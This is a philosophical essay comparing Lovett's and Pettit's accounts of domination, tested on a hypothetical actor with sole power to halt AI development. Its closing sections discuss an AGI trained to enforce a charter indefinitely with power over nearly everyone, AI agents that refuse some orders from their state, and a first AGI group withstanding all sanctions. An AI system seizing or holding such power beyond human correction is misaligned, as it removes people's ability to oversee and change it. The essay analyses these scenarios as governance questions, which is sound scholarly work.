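A goal can constrain a power-holder only if other people can tell when the power-holder has departed from it. Suppose the charter told the halting actor to stop models that would give serious help to someone building a biological weapon. Outside experts could examine a borderline model and argue that the actor had judged it wrongly. If the charter instead told the actor to do what is best for humanity, the actor could defend almost any halt. The invented charter gives no goal, so when its engineers have to judge whether a project has passed a test, they are less constrained than the Federal Reserve is.

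Pettit's expert bodies work to a brief that the people affected can change. Lovett's definition requires only that those people know the brief and that something reliably holds the experts to it.

Whoever makes the rules also has discretion. Lovett's encyclopedia article warns that rules which change every day are no better than no rules. For the laboratory, Article 4 of the charter is therefore as important as Article 2. If the actor could amend the charter by posting a new text on its website, it would be no different from the published actor. Requiring a year's notice and the consent of an independent tribunal would leave it far less discretion, though some body would still have the power to amend the charter.

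The article describes enhanced democracy as the standard republican remedy for both kinds of discretion. Lovett recommends many of the same institutions for contesting decisions as Pettit does, but they disagree about whether those institutions are part of what non-arbitrary power is or a way to achieve it.

### Why leave democracy out of the definition?

One of Lovett's reasons for his definition is that it does not depend on a theory of the common good. Samuel Arnold and John Harris hold that power is non-arbitrary when it tracks what is good for all citizens. Lovett objected in 2022 that this might turn the study of domination into the study of the common good, because once we knew what the common good was, we would have no separate reason to worry about domination.

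As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, there would still be the question of how to make sure that power reliably serves the common good. That seems a good reply to Lovett. But a more practical argument favours him. People disagree about the common good, so some will always experience power exercised in its name as the imposition of somebody else's will. A court could decide whether the halting actor had broken Article 2 without deciding whether advanced AI is good for humanity. This argument has less force against Pettit, because his control account relies on terms that people are themselves ready to accept and so also does without an independent theory of the common good.

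Lovett also wants to keep domination distinct from injustice in general. He imagines a community that regulates its members' lives down to the smallest detail, but always strictly by rules that everybody knows. Its members are largely free from arbitrary power but have hardly any choices. Most people would not want to live there, and Lovett takes this to show that we value non-interference as well as non-domination.

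Lovett's account therefore differs from Pettit's on the extreme charter whose tests no project could pass. Lovett could say that, once something reliably holds the actor to the charter, the officials who apply it do not dominate the laboratories, even though the laboratories are unfree in the sense that they have few options, and are perhaps victims of an unjust policy. In 2010 he applied the same reasoning even to apartheid, accepting that it might cease to dominate if its officials strictly followed explicit rules, although it would remain oppressive.

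Keeping the two apart means that non-domination cannot be the only thing that matters. In a review of *The Well-Ordered Republic*, the political theorist Eric MacGilvray (2023) points to several passages where Lovett lets other values outweigh it, including in special cases such as parenting and political activism. Lovett also suggests that markets might be worth having even if they inherently involved domination. Someone who accepts these exceptions could argue that the danger from AI justifies a dominating power to halt its development, but this would not show that the power was non-arbitrary.

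Lovett's remaining reason concerns democracy. In 2010 he allowed that democracy might turn out to be the most effective way to reduce domination, but he thought this conclusion should rest on substantive argument and not on the analysis of a concept. If popular control is part of what freedom means, then people without it are unfree by definition, and someone who doubts the value of democracy will reject the definition. Lovett's approach lets republicans compare democracies with other systems to find out which leaves people less exposed to arbitrary power, although the comparison might not always favour democracy.

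### What changed by 2022

In *A Republic of Law*, Lovett (2016) developed the legal side of his account from legal positivism, the view that what the law is depends on social facts and not on whether the law is morally good. This fits his earlier definition well, because whether rules constrain a power-holder is then a question of fact too. He also argued that the rule of law is valuable for its own sake, because people need it to regard one another as fellow free citizens, with nobody the master of anyone else.

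*The Well-Ordered Republic* requires popular control as well as law. As MacGilvray explains, the book rests on three principles. The *non-domination* principle makes reducing domination the main concern in designing laws and institutions. The *empire of law* principle requires law to control all use of coercive force, whether by officials or by private citizens. The *popular control* principle requires public officials to be meaningfully accountable to the people they rule. The enforced actor could satisfy the empire of law principle, but nothing in its description satisfies the popular control principle.

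By 2022 Lovett had also relaxed his account of which constraints reduce domination, and thought that "any sort of public constraint" on one party's ability to frustrate another's choices might be suitable. Presumably a treaty or another body's veto could qualify, like a code of rules, if it were public and actually constrained the actor.

Lovett also dropped his 2010 requirement that one party must have more power than another to dominate it. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt had challenged this requirement with the example of two equally skilled gunslingers in a place without law, either of whom could shoot the other at will, and Lovett accepted that domination can be mutual. The change matters for proposals to give the parties to a treaty keys to one another's AI infrastructure. Under Lovett's later theory, unlike his 2010 one, equally powerful parties could dominate one another unless something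 public constrained how each of them used its key.

The most important change for the halting actor comes from *Domination and democratic legislation* (Ingham and Lovett, 2022), which argues that any authority to make laws, even a democratic one, creates a new site of domination because legislation can frustrate people's choices. This contradicts Pettit's view of equally shared control, but the paper still defends democracy, using a simple mathematical model to prove that democratic procedures minimise how much citizens are dominated if everyone is to be equally free.

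A small example makes both halves of their conclusion plausible. Suppose three laboratories can amend the charter by majority vote. Any two could still combine against the third, so the vote has not removed domination. But if one laboratory could amend the charter alone, it would dominate the other two without being dominated by anyone.

Lovett still seems to hold the core of his 2010 view. His encyclopedia article presents the procedural definition and cites the 2010 and 2022 books for it. With Ingham, he defends democracy as a means of reducing domination, which would make little sense if the definition already included popular control. In *Response to Frank Lovett's Review of Liberal Freedom*, MacGilvray also reports that Lovett treats self-government as a secondary concern. He and Lovett disagree about whether excluding some people from politics could, in special cases, be consistent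 with reducing domination. It is hard to see how such a case could arise if popular control were part of the definition of freedom.

Some evidence points the other way. MacGilvray also quotes Lovett as saying that republicans have strong reasons to favour the most democratic form of popular control available. And in *Response to Eric MacGilvray's Review of The Well-Ordered Republic* (2023), Lovett criticises the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who measured a citizen's liberty by how few restraints the government imposed, whether or not the citizen had shared in making that government. Lovett finds no trace of concern for republican freedom in this view. But this criticism is compatible with Lovett's own definition, since Spencer also ignored whether anything constrained the government.

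In *Freedom in the Well-ordered Republic* (2025), a reply to Lovett's book, Pettit praises Lovett's account but argues that it focuses too exclusively on the freedom of choices and should make room for the freedom of persons. A certificate secures one choice, to carry out a particular run, but it may do little for a researcher's standing as an equal of the people who wrote the charter.

Lovett's later work also makes the certificate less decisive than it would have been in 2010. The certificate still reduces domination of the laboratory, because officials can no longer refuse it a run at will. But if all legislative authority is a site of domination, so is the authority to write and amend the charter. The controlled actor has the same problem, since those who outvoted the laboratory could still frustrate its choices. For the later Lovett, then, both actors dominate the laboratory, but the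 enforced actor dominates it more because the laboratory has no share in the power to change the rules.

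## Do rules written by the powerful still dominate?

In his 2012 article, Lovett tested his account on a case that resembles the enforced actor. One group in a society holds most of the power and uses it on the other groups directly, without restraint and for its own benefit. The weaker groups cannot challenge its position, so they ask only that it write down its rights and privileges and let independent judges enforce them impartially. The powerful group eventually agrees. It expects to lose little, because it will design the rules to suit itself.

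Suppose members of the powerful group used to take whatever cattle they liked from a farmer in a weaker group. Under the new code they may take one animal in ten each autumn, and a judge will make them give back anything more. The levy is unjust, but the farmer no longer has to stay on good terms with every neighbour who might want his cattle. Lovett offers his case of such a code as evidence that public, enforced rules can reduce domination even when they do not express the will of the people who live under them.

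He had gone further in 2010, when he accepted that a strictly rule-governed apartheid might be oppressive without being dominating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he said the same of Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South. The farmer's case does not support this stronger claim, because it shows only that rules can reduce domination.

### Who can change the code?

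Independent judges can hold officials and private members of the ruling group to the code, but they cannot stop the group from changing it. If the group can pass a law raising the levy from one animal in ten to one in two, no effective rule constrains its power to set the levy, and that power is arbitrary by Lovett's definition. The group therefore still dominates the farmer, even if the people who collect the cattle no longer do.

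Pettit makes a similar point about benevolent dictators in his 2019 chapter. A dictator's subjects depend on him both for having a law that protects their liberties and for being allowed to enjoy those liberties on the same terms as everyone else. Independent judges could end the second kind of dependence but not the first. Pettit gives the historical example of the British Parliament, which in 1766 repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies. At the same time, Parliament claimed full power to make laws binding the colonists, so they had no security against another tax.

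A caste system whose rulers can legislate as they please therefore involves domination on both accounts. The accounts disagree when something constrains the lawmakers but the people living under the laws have no part in constraining them. Suppose the empire in the neglected colony example had adopted a code that capped the colony's taxes and listed the subjects on which the empire could legislate, and that a court the empire could not overrule enforced the code. Within those limits, the empire alone would still choose the colony's laws. Lovett could say that the colonists had become freer, and that tighter limits would make them freer still. On his account, with tight enough limits, independence would add almost nothing to their freedom, though it might bring them other goods. Pettit would say that the colonists still had a master, though one whose power was now limited.

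I find Pettit's verdict more natural here, since republicans have long used the colony to show why people need to govern themselves. Lovett later held that any authority to make laws is a site of domination, so he can also say that the colonists remain dominated.

### The gunman's accomplice

Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, argues that apartheid would dominate Black South Africans even if its laws were perfectly enforced. Blunt imagines that the white minority writes discriminatory laws and sets up an independent judiciary to apply them impartially. Black South Africans know what the law requires of them and can go to court if an official exceeds it. Blunt accepts that no individual official then dominates them, but they had no part in making the laws that fix their status and cannot challenge those laws.

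Blunt compares this to a robbery. A gunman tells a passer-by to hand over his money or die. The gunman has brought an accomplice, who will beat the gunman with a rubber cosh if he shoots after getting the wallet. Blunt argues that on Lovett's account nobody dominates the passer-by, because he knows the rule and can rely on it. Yet the accomplice doesn't change the fact that the gunman imposed the rule.

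Lovett has a fairly good reply to the robbery example. Nothing constrained the gunman when he chose his rule, so Lovett can agree that the gunman held arbitrary power at that moment. Once the rule is in place and the accomplice really will enforce it, the gunman's power is no longer arbitrary on Lovett's account, but he is still committing a robbery, and we can explain why that is wrong without a theory of domination.

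Apartheid is harder for Lovett, because the exclusion lasts as long as the laws do. As Blunt notes, Lovett's answer in 2010 was that unfairness can explain what is wrong with such a regime. One way to test this answer is to imagine a caste code that gives the excluded group schools, parks and wages as good as everyone else's but no say in the law. Goods are now distributed fairly, so any remaining complaint is that other people decide how the group's members may live. Lovett could call this political inequality and deny that it makes them unfree. But a kind master may also provide well for his slaves, and republicans do not say that the slaves' only complaint is about inequality.

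Blunt concludes that domination can be "systemic" as well as "interactional". It is interactional when one party can interfere arbitrarily with another, and systemic when arbitrary power has shaped the institutions that set people's positions. For example, a state with an established church might bar members of other sects from its best universities. An admissions officer who rejects such an applicant is only following the rule and may regret it. Blunt calls this officer an "agent of domination", who upholds the system, as opposed to a "dominating agent", who could admit or reject applicants at will.

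Blunt faults Pettit for paying too little attention to systems, but Pettit's 2019 chapter reaches much the same verdict as Blunt does by treating the state as an agent in its own right. A judge who has no real choice about a sentence does not impose it at will, and so does not dominate the prisoner, though the state that requires the sentence still may. On this view, someone living under a perfectly rule-governed apartheid would be under the power of the apartheid state, even if every official was only doing a job. This seems simpler than saying that a system dominates people, and it still gives them an agent to complain to.

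### Power whose holders consult only themselves

McCammon's idea of deliberative isolation helps explain why rules reduce domination, but it also supports an objection to Lovett. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group can make laws by consulting only its own members, as white people did under Jim Crow and apartheid. Rules that make each member of such a group less isolated may then strengthen the group's isolated power.

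A segregation law shows how rules written by the powerful can still dominate. It binds even shopkeepers who would gladly serve everyone. Black customers no longer depend on each shopkeeper's mood, but they lose the help of sympathetic shopkeepers. When a powerful group disciplines its own members, the people it excludes have fewer ways around its decisions.

Lovett could accept much of this. His account already condemns the power of a group that answers to nobody when it legislates, because that power is unconstrained. But he would disagree about the remedy. For Lovett, an outside court that struck down the worst laws would be a suitable constraint even if it never heard from the excluded group. On McCammon's view, the court would make the lawmakers less isolated, since they would have to consider someone else's judgment, but they could still ignore what the excluded people had to say.

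### Interests, consent and control

Arnold and Harris would condemn the caste code for a different reason. In 2017 they argued for returning to what they regard as Pettit's earliest and best view, that power must track what is good for everyone as citizens. Nothing forces the people who wrote the caste code to track that good, and the judges hold officials to rules that serve only some of the population.

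Lovett's reply, that this turns the study of domination into the study of the common good, is weak in the caste case because hardly anyone now thinks caste is good for everybody. It is stronger in the case of the halting actor. People who think advanced AI is deadly and people who think it is safe will disagree about whether a threshold of 10^25 operations serves the public, and therefore, on Arnold and Harris's view, about whether the actor dominates anyone. The philosopher Victoria Costa has suggested a narrower standard, which avoids having to settle the whole of the common good by considering only whether a power-holder could treat people in ways that seem wrong on their face. But caste may not seem wrong on its face to people in a long-established caste society.

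Sharon (2016), in *Domination and the Rule of Law*, rejects most republicans' assumption that the rule of law is compatible with freedom because it is non-arbitrary. Sharon doubts the definitions of non-arbitrary power based on consent, interests and control, and argues that the rule of law satisfies none of them. The weaker groups under the caste code, for example, asked for it only because they could get nothing better, it works against their interests, and they do not control it. The code could still be public, stable and impartially enforced.

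Lovett can reply that he holds none of these definitions, and that the rule of law satisfies his own almost automatically. But Sharon also argues that power can dominate without discretion, and that discretionary power doesn't always dominate. If so, the amount of discretion an official has left is a poor measure of domination. Lovett could call the cases without discretion oppression rather than domination, as he did with apartheid, but he would still have to explain why a government that is closely accountable to its citizens makes them less free whenever it uses its judgment.

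### What counts against the control account

Most of these cases favour Pettit, but his account also has difficulties. One voter among fifty million controls almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that if such voters should be content with a fair share of control, the theory relies on a moral idea, fairness. Pettit could answer that he asks for equal shares, which anyone can check without making a moral judgment. That is true, but he also has to show that an equal share is enough. He argues that nobody can reasonably demand more control than others have, which is a judgment about what people owe one another. Pettit wanted a descriptive account of arbitrary power, but here his does not look purely descriptive. Lovett has less trouble, because whether a court can stop an official is a question of fact.

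Suppose the judges act only on their own initiative and never hear complaints from the weaker groups. The farmer has then gained no control over anybody. If power could be non-arbitrary only when the farmer controlled it, the reform would not have made him any freer, even though his neighbours can no longer take his cattle at will. That is hard to believe, and the same would be true of many reforms that kings and colonial governments have made without asking their subjects.

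Pettit can avoid this result, because on his view someone dominates others only if he can interfere with them more or less at will. A neighbour who must answer to a judge cannot take cattle at will, so only the lawmakers still dominate the farmer. But this reply concedes to Lovett that rules can end domination by the people they bind, even if the people they protect had no hand in writing or enforcing them. I think Lovett is right about the officials who apply a code and Pettit about the people who make it.

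It is also unclear whether popular control would free individuals from domination. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that citizens strong enough to resist their government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual citizen. If so, the farmer might escape the ruling caste's power but still be subject to that of the people as a whole.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit replies that the people are a team that can act together only in ways the constitution has already laid out, such as voting or challenging officials in court. Unlike a government, they cannot form new plans as a body. He compares them to drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no plan for jointly attacking cyclists. Kolodny objects that the people could harm someone simply by ceasing to restrain the government. Pettit answers that having a plan for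 restraining it does not give them a plan for stopping.

This is a good reply to the fear that the people might suddenly turn on somebody. It is less convincing about an electoral majority, which has a ready plan for harming a minority: voting for a party that promises it. Pettit needs entrenched rights and independent courts to prevent that, so his account also depends on rules that a majority cannot easily change.

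### Comparing the verdicts

The two accounts give these verdicts on four kinds of power:

| Case | Control account | Rule-following account |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable master | Arbitrary, because the slave can foresee what the master does but cannot direct it | Arbitrary, because the master has habits but nothing holds him to them |
| Codified caste | Officials do not act at will, but the group that makes the code dominates | Officials do not dominate, but the lawmakers do unless something public constrains them |
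| Central bank | Non-arbitrary if the people can oversee it and change its brief | Non-arbitrary if its goals and means are public and something holds it to them |
| Elected government with wide discretion | Non-arbitrary if citizens share control equally and effectively enough to pass the tough-luck test | Arbitrary to the extent that rules, procedures and public goals leave its choices open |

The accounts agree about the predictable master, since neither treats predictability as freedom. They also agree about the Federal Reserve, but only because it belongs to a democracy. They could disagree about a colony's central bank if the empire chose its published inflation target and a court enforced it. Lovett could find the bank's power non-arbitrary, but Pettit could not, because the people who live with its decisions have no way to change the target.

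Lovett's account is more demanding than Pettit's in the case of the elected government. Suppose a party wins an election in a country with few constitutional limits and may restructure whole industries as it sees fit. The election determined who would govern but placed few limits on what the winners could do before the next one, so on Lovett's account they have a good deal of arbitrary power. Pettit would not consider an election sufficient either, but he could accept wide discretion if citizens had other effective ways to challenge its use. Sharon's claim that discretion need not dominate fits Pettit's verdict here, and the claim that power without discretion can dominate fits his verdict on codified caste.

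### What the enforced actor gives up and what it keeps

The enforced actor is in roughly the same position as the powerful group after codification. Its rules take away much of its power. Suppose that a researcher publicly calls the actor incompetent a month before her laboratory is due to start a run that passes every test. The published actor could punish her by withholding the certificate, so she would have reason to keep quiet. The enforced actor could not withhold it, so she could criticize the actor without fearing for the certificate.

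The charter reflects the actor's own choices. The actor set the threshold at 10^25 operations rather than a hundredth of that, and it decided what the tests would measure and who could change them. Article 3 applies the same rule to everyone, including the actor, but a uniform rule can still favor its author. Suppose the actor trains models itself and the tests require a monitoring method it already uses. Its own projects would pass without extra work, while other laboratories would have to rebuild their systems or stop. An engineer who refused those laboratories certificates would, like Blunt's admissions officer, be applying a rule that somebody else had chosen.

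The thought experiment stipulates that the actor has good intentions, so it would probably not write the tests to favour itself, but the laboratories would still depend on its will remaining good whenever it had the power to write rules for them. Pettit's 2019 chapter explains why this holds even if the actor's goodwill is a firm virtue and not a passing mood. A virtuous ruler can become corrupt or give in to a moment of weakness, and Pettit argues that we could not call it virtue if the ruler were incapable of acting badly.

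Article 4, the amendment procedure, determines how long the actor has that power. If the actor can amend the charter alone after a year's notice, it keeps its full power to make rules but must use it more slowly. The laboratories gain time to prepare for a new threshold but cannot prevent it. If an independent tribunal must approve each amendment, the actor has also given up some of its power as a lawmaker. Lovett could count this as a real reduction in domination. Pettit would point out that two bodies now make the rules together and the laboratories control neither.

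If nobody can amend the charter, the actor no longer has the power to make rules. Blunt considers an extreme case of this kind, in which a lawgiver establishes apartheid and dies, and machines that nobody can reprogram enforce the laws from then on. Blunt tentatively calls this "pure" systemic domination. Lovett gives an example that suggests the opposite, in which all the slaveholders on an island leave one night and never return. Slavery remains legal there, but nobody is left to dominate the slaves. However, the freed islanders can do as they like, unlike the people under Blunt's machines.

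Pettit's remark that later generations under a robot government would be subject to the will of its founders suggests that he would side with Blunt. But the remark fits poorly with his view that domination requires an existing agent with the power to interfere, since dead founders can't interfere with anyone. If the tests in an unchangeable charter turned out to be badly wrong, people living under it would have a serious complaint, but it would be that nobody could correct the tests, not that anyone dominated them.

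The enforced actor therefore does not dominate laboratories when it decides whether to certify their runs, because it cannot refuse to certify a run that passes. It does dominate them as the author of the charter, as long as it can rewrite the charter and they have no control over the changes. An amendment procedure that constrained the actor without giving the laboratories a say would reduce this domination but, on Pettit's account, would not end it.

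## Can an actor with sole power to halt AI bind itself to rules?

The enforced actor differs from the published one only if something can hold it to its charter. In *Of Civil Laws*, chapter 26 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign, whether one man or an assembly, is not subject to the laws it makes, since it can repeal any that trouble it. He reasoned that someone who can be free at will is already free, and so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

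The argument applies to the published actor, which can delete Article 2 whenever it wants to refuse a certificate. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin went further and held that the idea of a limited sovereign is incoherent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on constitutionalism, he reasoned that all law is a sovereign's command and that nobody can command himself except figuratively.

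### Hart's reply

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered both of them in *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a king called Rex, whose subjects obey him out of habit. When Rex dies, their habit of obeying him gives his son no right to their obedience. The son's first order can be law only if the society already accepts a rule about who succeeds Rex. Lawmakers therefore owe their position to rules, and those rules can limit the laws they make. A rule might, for instance, make any law of Rex's invalid if it allows imprisonment without trial.

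Hart calls such a limit a disability rather than a duty. If Rex decrees imprisonment without trial, he has disobeyed nobody, but he has failed to make a law. The courts will ignore the decree, so the limit works without a superior to punish him. Similarly, if the halting actor posted a lower threshold on its website without following Article 4, the old threshold would still be the rule, and engineers who accepted the charter would keep issuing certificates under it.

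Hart also thought that lawmakers could be bound by the laws they make, and in *The Variety of Laws* he compared legislation to promising. People who make a promise use existing rules to put themselves under an obligation. This is awkward for Hobbes, because the person who makes a promise cannot cancel it, but the person who receives it can. Hart admits that the comparison is imperfect, since a law usually has no promisee with a special claim to its performance. A charter could supply one if Article 4 required the laboratories' consent to any change in Article 2. The laboratories could then release the actor from its obligation, but the actor could not release itself.

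In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart gives two conditions for a legal system to exist. Private citizens must generally obey the law, for whatever reason. Officials must also treat the rules that identify valid law as common public standards, and criticise one another for departing from them. Hart concedes that a society where only officials accepted the rules in this way might be "deplorably sheeplike", and that its sheep might end in the slaughterhouse, but he sees no reason to deny that it would have law.

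The halting actor's officials are the people who run the tests, sign the certificates and operate whatever stops a training run. If they treat the director's word as final, Article 4 places no legal limit on anyone. Even if they don't, an invalid halt still stops the run, whereas an invalid decree from Rex has no effect until officials act on it. Hart shows that the idea of a legal limit on a supreme lawmaker is coherent. But the halting actor's distinctive power is physical, so a rule can restrain it only through the people or mechanisms between the decision and the halt. The charter has many chances to work if shutting down a data centre takes two hundred technicians, but almost none if the director has a switch in the office.

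The philosopher Gerald Postema asks more of ordinary people than Hart does. In *Tempering Arbitrary Power*, Tamanaha (2024) reports Postema's view that the rule of law is robust only where officials and subjects take responsibility for holding one another to account. Tamanaha objects that this theory asks too much and does not suit international law, under which an actor able to halt AI worldwide would operate. Even if Tamanaha is right about what law requires in general, only outsiders are left to enforce the charter if the actor's own officials side with the director.

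### Promises, character, incentives and incapacity

An actor that wants laboratories to rely on its charter can commit itself to the charter in four ways. It can promise to follow the rules, have a settled character that makes it likely to follow them, have an incentive to follow them because a breach would harm it more than it helped, or make itself unable to break them. Such a commitment matters when, for example, a laboratory has passed every test but a new director who dislikes the laboratory wants to refuse the certificate.

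| Commitment | What would allow the refusal |
|---|---|
| Promise | A decision to break the actor's word |
| Settled character | A change of heart or of leadership |
| Incentive | A gain larger than the cost, or the disappearance of whoever imposes the cost |
| Incapacity | New means of refusing, to replace those the actor gave up |

*freeing thucydides*, an essay on why states go to war, argues that promises protect a country least when it most needs protection. The country's neighbours can promise not to exploit its weakness if it disarms, but once it has disarmed they can break their word at will. Laboratories would be in the same position if they let the actor install shut-off devices in their chips in return for a promise about how it would use them.

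In *On the People's Terms*, as Daniel Guillery recounts in *Domination and enforcement*, Pettit imagined a society without a state in which everyone is moral, so the rich and powerful never interfere with other people's basic liberties or let anyone go without the resources they need. Pettit still found domination there, because the weak would be secure only as long as the strong remained moral. Lovett likewise denies that self-restraint reduces domination, so on both accounts the actor's promises and good character do not make the laboratory any freer.

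An incentive can do more to bind the actor, depending on where it comes from. If the actor earns fees from the laboratories it certifies, it has a reason to certify them, but a director who cares more about revenge than money can ignore that reason. Pettit requires people's influence over a government to be unconditioned, and he thinks it is when they are disposed to rise up against abuses and the government is disposed to back down. The penalty for a breach therefore has to come from somebody who would impose it because of the breach.

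The actor would bind itself most securely by making itself unable to break its rules. But it cannot destroy all its means of halting AI, because then it could no longer halt AI at all. It would have to lose the ability to stop certified runs while keeping the ability to stop uncertified ones.

### Enforcement without a superior

Hobbes assumed that only a superior could bind a sovereign. Economists and political scientists have since studied how rulers come to keep their word when they have no superior but depend on other people for money or support.

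The standard example is England after the revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had been unreliable debtors. In 1672 Charles II suspended repayments to the bankers who had lent to him, and no court could make him resume. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the revolution changed this because the Crown now needed Parliament's agreement to raise taxes, judges no longer served at the king's pleasure, and Parliament had shown that it could replace a king who overstepped. Lenders responded by lending more at lower rates. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest it paid fell from 14 per cent on a loan of 1693 to 3 per cent by the 1730s.

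Later historians have questioned part of this. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for decades after 1688, and that wars explained much of the movement. Investors may have taken a long time to trust the new arrangement. It is harder to dispute that the government borrowed sums no Stuart king could have raised after it lost the power to repudiate its debts on its own.

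Parliament could act as a body because it already met, debated and voted. Subjects without a parliament need another way to coordinate. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Weingast modelled a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups. If both groups withdraw support whenever the ruler violates either group's rights, the ruler will respect those rights. But the groups may disagree about what counts as a violation, and the ruler can exploit this by robbing one group and sharing the proceeds with the other. A constitution helps by giving both groups the same public list of acts to resist.

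Suppose, for example, that the halting actor gains 10 units of whatever it values by wrongly refusing a certificate. Five outside parties supply things it needs: a chip manufacturer, a power company, a bank, and two governments that host its sites. The actor loses 4 units for each party that withdraws cooperation. It still comes out 6 units ahead if one withdraws and 2 ahead if two do. If three withdraw, it loses 12 units and ends up 2 worse off than if it had followed the charter.

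No party wants to make a sacrifice that fails. Assume that each will join in if it thinks success more likely than not, which means that it must expect at least two of the other four to join. If it believes that each of the others will join with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least two do so is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³.

When *p* is 0.3, the chance is about 35 per cent, so the party stays out. The other four reason the same way, so nobody acts, even though all five may think the actor is in the wrong. When *p* is 0.9, the chance is more than 99 per cent, so all five join.

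A public rule helps because it raises *p*. If the actor had promised only to treat laboratories reasonably, the bank might find the refusal unreasonable but have no idea whether the power company agreed. Under Article 2, the question is whether the project passed the published tests, and if the results are public too, everyone can see the answer. The charter must also be common knowledge, so that each party knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Even if both the bank and the power company have read the charter privately, the bank will set *p* low if it suspects that the power company has not. The power company will also hesitate if it suspects that the bank has this doubt.

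Lovett's definition lists common knowledge and effectiveness as separate conditions, but when several independent parties must enforce a rule, it is effective largely because each of them knows that the others know it too. This is the best argument for publishing a charter. Those who could restrain the actor can use the charter to decide when to act together, though the text alone does not restrain the actor.

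The arrangement has weaknesses that publicity cannot fix. Since three sanctions are enough, each party may hope that others will take on the burden, and if three of the five reason this way, the sanctions fail. The actor can also buy support. If three parties agree not to sanction it, the other two have no reason to act alone. The actor then keeps its whole gain of 10, from which it can offer each of the three a little over 3. Parties will resist such offers if they expect to become victims themselves and need the others' help, but a chip manufacturer with no training runs of its own has little reason to expect that.

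### Whether the actor could be immune to sanctions

An actor with sole power to halt AI may still need electricity, money, staff and land. Even a sole supplier can be vulnerable in other ways. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it still needs export licences from the Dutch government.

The actor could, however, use its power to halt AI to fight back. If the bank and the two governments have AI projects, the actor can threaten to stop those projects, and a party that would have joined the sanctions on an even chance of success may now want to be nearly certain of it. The actor could also reduce its dependence on others. If its own AI systems designed its chips, ran its power stations and guarded its sites, the sanctions would harm it less. Once the harm from each sanction is 2 or less, all five together cannot outweigh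 a gain of 10.

How the actor gained its power therefore matters a great deal. A company that could halt AI because every chip contained its shut-off device would still be subject to some country's laws and depend on its customers. In Yudkowsky's argument, the first group to build AGI uses it to stop everybody else. That group's lead might let it both halt AI and withstand every sanction. Hobbes's conclusion that such an actor cannot bind itself would then hold in practice, even though Hart showed that self-binding is coherent in theory.

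### Does an effective enforcer become the new master?

Some lawyers of Hobbes's time said that only Parliament could control the common law. Hobbes replied that this was true only if nobody else could dissolve Parliament, because whoever has the right to dissolve a body also has the right to control it. By this reasoning, if a court can shut down the halting actor, the court is the real sovereign, and the laboratories are subject to the court instead of the actor.

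English history gives the worry some support. After 1688, Parliament made kings keep their promises, but it later claimed full power over the American colonists. Limits on the king did not protect the colonists from an unrestrained Parliament.

Dividing enforcement among five parties prevents any one of them from overpowering the actor alone, but any three can do so together. If three threatened to withdraw cooperation unless the actor refused certificates to a laboratory they disliked, the actor would lose 12 by holding out. Whether this amounts to domination depends on how ready the three are to act together. Lovett (2022) holds that a group can dominate if it is a "latent team", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as a group that has already solved, or is about to solve, the problem of coordinating. The encyclopedia contrasts a professor facing a class with a homeless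 man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet. The students could drive the professor out if they all tried, but none of them has reason to expect the others to join in, whereas the diners and waiters can count on one another to remove the man.

Lovett and Pettit used this distinction in a 2019 reply to Simpson. Guillery reports that they held that people can act together against someone only if they share the wish to, know that they share it, and know of a common strategy for acting on it. By that test, the charter might make the five parties a latent team against breaches of Article 2 but only a collection of organisations for other purposes.

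Guillery doubts that people's readiness to resist can be limited to good causes. People who have learned to rise up in defence of their constitution will still be able to do so if they misread it in a way that targets a minority. This is a serious problem for a vague charter. If the five parties had coordinated around a duty to keep AI safe, they could turn on any laboratory they came to regard as unsafe. The problem is less serious for Article 2, because a misreading would have to contradict published test results.

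Guillery's main objection, which is close to Moen's, is harder to answer. A single citizen whom the state persecutes can do nothing unless many others are willing to help. Guillery concludes that this citizen is no better protected than the weak members of Pettit's stateless moral society, who could also call on their neighbours. A laboratory under the five-party arrangement is in the same position, because it has no sanction of its own and depends on three organisations deciding that its certificate is worth the trouble.

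Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, since even a court needs people to carry out its orders. The arrangement is still a large improvement on the published actor, where one director can refuse the certificate alone. A refusal now succeeds only if at least three separate organisations also let it pass, even though each has a public reason to object. But the laboratory has no standing in the arrangement, and this is the part of Pettit's theory that enforcement by third parties does not satisfy.

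### Handing the charter to a machine

If the actor cannot rely on people to enforce the charter, it might give the task to an AI system. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how this could work in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), and Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates and extends their argument. In their scenario, a dominant power, perhaps a country or a company, wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue its enforcement. It then gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident or attack can destroy them all. It also periodically reloads the original version to check that later ones have not drifted, which Forethought compares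 to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means.

Countries could bind themselves to treaties by a similar method, provided that each could verify that the others' enforcement systems were loyal to the treaty. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes a more modest version, in which a state's AI agents follow its instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The halting actor could adopt either design. If an AI system controlled the shut-off mechanism and refused to stop certified runs, the actor could still halt uncertified projects but not certified ones, which is the selective incapacity it needs.

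Agents that only refuse unlawful orders offer less security than the constitutional AGI, because the actor could still build other agents that obey. The constitutional AGI would prevent this, since its job includes detecting and stopping attempts to build such agents. But to make the actor incapable of breaking the rules, the AGI would need power over the actor, and therefore over nearly everyone else.

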